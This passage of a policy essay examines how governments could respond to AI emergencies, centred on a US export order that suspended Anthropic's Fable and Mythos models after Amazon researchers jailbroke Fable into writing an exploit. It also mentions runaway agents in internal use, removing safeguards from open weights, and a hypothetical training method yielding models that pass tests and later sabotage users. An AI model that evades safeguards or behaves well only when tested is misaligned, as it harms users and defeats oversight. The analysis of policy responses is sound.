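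According to the law firm Spencer Fane's commentary *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The shutdown affected the NSA, which had been using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

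The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get around its safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration says Anthropic did not take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as routine defensive work and reports that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial reason to play the matter down. But anybody with the other models could repeat the tests, and the government has not published evidence that contradicts them.

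The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations, all American, on a list attached to his letter, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, a share of its computing power for testing, and prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks.

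One cabinet member made a company withdraw a model worldwide in an evening, without consulting an ally or a court. It is less clear whether he had the legal power to do so. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. But the law covers exports, and Anthropic's customers abroad never receive the model, since they only send it questions and get answers.

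Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked the department for its legal basis and its evidence, and whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

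This precedent would help only partly against a runaway agent. Lutnick's order restricted who could use the models, but it did not prevent Anthropic's American employees from running them inside the company. OpenAI's agents went wrong during that kind of internal use. To stop such an agent, a government would need the power to order the developer to shut down its internal systems, and an export rule does not clearly provide that power.

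### A model that nobody can recall

An order to the developer cannot stop a model once other people have its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Thieves might steal the weights, or a company might publish them for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that people can copy published weights indefinitely and can retrain a model to remove its safeguards at little cost. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence forbade military use, but its openly released models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work.

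A company can prevent an emergency involving its own model by guarding the weights or choosing not to publish them. Özcan and colleagues observe, however, that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. Once a model's weights have been stolen or published, many parties have to respond at once. Each target has to strengthen its own defences, and cloud companies can close the accounts of attackers who rent their computers.

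The US and Chinese governments could also limit the computing power available to attackers. The chip restrictions that Washington tightened in November also cover data centres outside China where Chinese entities can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times. Such limits could hinder an attacker who wanted to run thousands of copies of a large model, but would do little against one who needed only a few. In pilot ratings, Mengesha and colleagues tentatively found that the capabilities needed only in the worst scenarios all involved containing computing power, models, their deployment or infrastructure. But governments cannot contain a model that is already on thousands of hard drives.

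It is uncertain how soon attackers would have an open model as good as the best closed one. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task, and in mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues described them as catching up within a few months. Both estimates are old for this field. The Fable dispute provides a newer but narrower comparison. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series of open-weight models, was one of the models that found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit, so open models had no lag on that task. They probably still lagged on the hardest hacking tasks, since Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 outperforms every other model and nearly all human experts.

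If there is a gap, restricting the best closed model gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool:

Time for repairs = months until attackers have an equal model − months defenders wait for access

If the gap is six months, a defender who waits three months for permission to use the closed model loses half of the advantage. The 18-day suspension would have used up about a tenth of it. A restriction that keeps out both attackers and defenders helps defenders only if they use the time to improve their security in other ways.

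### A flood of newly found flaws

With a model like Mythos, a few companies could find flaws in software that the whole world uses, but they could not repair it all. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik routers, and had to report them to the manufacturer. MikroTik released repairs, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed, but each router's owner still had to install them.

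OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists organisations with access to the company's cyber models through a programme called Daybreak, including NATO's communications agency, the EU's cyber security agency (ENISA), the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. It also describes a review of 27 software projects by ENISA and the response team for EU institutions, which used models from OpenAI and others. The software's maintainers had assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed about 84 (95%) as genuine. OpenAI has reason to choose successful examples, and the percentage leaves out any reports that maintainers had not yet checked. Even so, a high rate of genuine flaws means that maintainers cannot ignore the reports, so work piles up for the people who write the repairs.

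The last organisation to install a repair sets the level of protection for everyone connected to it. Publishing a repair puts the slowest organisations at greater risk, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. Installing repairs in a hurry is also risky, as the NSA's outage in November suggested. One government cannot install repairs for the others, but it can require its own hospitals and power companies to install them promptly.

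If a model's supplier declines to help, the effect depends on whether another supplier exists. ENISA was invited to join Project Glasswing, but its spokesperson said the agency then learned it would not get access, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. Some early users kept the older Mythos Preview in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. By November ENISA was using OpenAI's models.

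A second American company is only a partial safeguard, though, because both companies answer to the same government. During the Anthropic dispute, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners. OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). During those weeks, a foreign hospital that wanted the newest model from either company had to wait for officials in Washington.

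### An accident that looks like an attack

Suppose again that an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power utility by accident. China could prevent a conflict by itself by waiting for an explanation, but if the break-in turned out to be deliberate, waiting would have given the attacker more time. The United States cannot settle the matter alone, because China might not believe that the break-in was an accident.

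Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If Chinese officials traced an intrusion to Mythos, they would therefore have to consider that someone had launched it deliberately. The suspicion is mutual. Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks.

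Bessent reported that Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. If both sides keep to the agreement, it would help a little, because a false alarm could not lead directly to an automated strike and officials would have some time to ask questions. But a person could still make the same mistake as a machine, and the agreement leaves unclear whether a retaliatory cyberattack would count as a major operation.

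If the government concerned refuses to explain, the developer might be able to. A company's public admission, backed by records that outside researchers have checked, could be more convincing than a rival government's denial. OpenAI gave outside researchers records of the Hugging Face attack, but their analysis came out more than six weeks after it. A government deciding whether to retaliate would need an answer within hours, and the developer's own government might forbid the company to give one.

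### A danger that calls for every leading developer to pause

Suppose researchers discover that a training method all the leading companies use produces models that behave well in tests and sabotage their users afterwards. This is a mutual-restraint problem, because if one company stops using the method, the others can still produce dangerous models.

A single developer can still buy some time. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for two, it keeps its lead and the world reaches the dangerous level two months later than it would have done. If it pauses for six, the rival gets there first, after three. The most it can delay the danger is by the length of its lead:

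Delay from pausing alone = the shorter of the pause and the lead

This would be enough if the companies could fix the training method quickly. When several American companies are nearly level, none of them can pause for long without falling behind the others. The US government could in principle order them all to pause, and then the length of the pause would depend on their lead over Chinese developers. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. If Chinese models were equally far behind, the United States could pause for a long time on its own without losing its lead. The Kimi result suggests they are closer than that on some tasks, and officials worried about losing the race will plan for the smaller gap.

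Stopping large AI training runs would require cooperation from unusually few governments, because the United States and China have about nine tenths of the world's AI computing power. If both agreed to stop, other countries would find it hard to take over. But each government would need to know that the other was keeping its promise, and a country secretly training a model would have every reason to say it had paused.

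Neither government seems ready to try. Chatham House notes that Anthropic repeated its call for a global pause in June and that the Trump administration finds this unacceptable. Bessent describes the lead of American laboratories as the best defence against Chinese models. That is an understandable reason not to slow down alone, but it does not apply to a pause that China also observes, except for the risk that China would cheat.

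The June order restricted access to finished models and did not stop American companies from training their successors, though it is sometimes treated as a step towards slowing AI down. Anthropic warned that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would halt new releases across the industry, because no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Even that would not pause development, because companies could keep working on models they cannot sell, at least until they run out of money.

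### Is access to a model like access to dollars?

After the order of 26 June, access to Mythos 5 looked much like access to a swap line. An American official kept a list of trusted institutions, and those left off it had no right of appeal. The EU won an offer of access after weeks of negotiations and lost it within days. G7 members discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that, like the swap lines, would divide countries into those with access and those without. The order and the swap lines also both had a strained legal basis, since the Commerce Department had to treat answering a question as an export and the Federal Reserve had to treat lending to a central bank as an open-market purchase.

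Europeans disagree about what this dependence means. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* argues that the suspension made the long-feared "kill switch", a power to cut off foreign users, a reality. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the suspension may have been a mistaken or excessive response to a genuine security concern, but was not a deliberate move against allies. American users and the NSA also lost access, which supports his view of the motive, but a hospital that has built its security around the model would lose that protection whatever the motive.

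The biggest difference from dollar swaps is that a user who finds a software flaw with Mythos still knows about it after the access ends, whereas the Federal Reserve gets its dollars back when a swap ends. An approved user might pass that knowledge on or use it in an attack, and no collateral would cover the losses of the victims, who would have had no part in the arrangement.

Users can also copy some of a model's ability without stealing its weights by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this. It predicts the government will argue that access therefore amounts to handing over the technology, and argues that this claim is legally weak. The practical worry is reasonable, though, and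 it means that Bagehot's advice to lend freely in a panic does not carry over to models, because each new user might be a defender or an attacker. Whoever shares a model has to judge what the partner will do with it, which is harder and takes longer than checking whether a partner can repay, as the Federal Reserve does.

Access to an AI model can also be withdrawn faster than a swap line. A bank that borrows dollars for 84 days keeps them for the full term, and the Federal Reserve must give the European Central Bank six months' notice to end their contract. Anthropic's customers lost their access in an evening. A country that relies on a foreign model for its defence therefore has less dependable help than a country with a swap line, even if both are on good terms with Washington.

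In another respect, the United States has less control over models than over dollars. Only the Federal Reserve can create dollars, but several companies in more than one country make capable models, and the weaker ones were good enough to reproduce what worried the government about Fable. Other countries can also try to build their own models. Shortly before the suspension, the European Commission proposed a law meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, though that is too slow to help in an emergency.

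The US government does not own the models. It can forbid a company to share one, but the export rules do not let it order the company to supply a foreign hospital. A foreign defender therefore needs approval from both the company and the US government.

The US government also has more mixed reasons to approve foreign use of American AI models than the Federal Reserve has to lend dollars abroad. The Fed's foreign lending calms American markets. When a foreign agency uses an American model to find software flaws, the repairs protect Americans who run the same software, but they may also fix flaws that American intelligence agencies were using.
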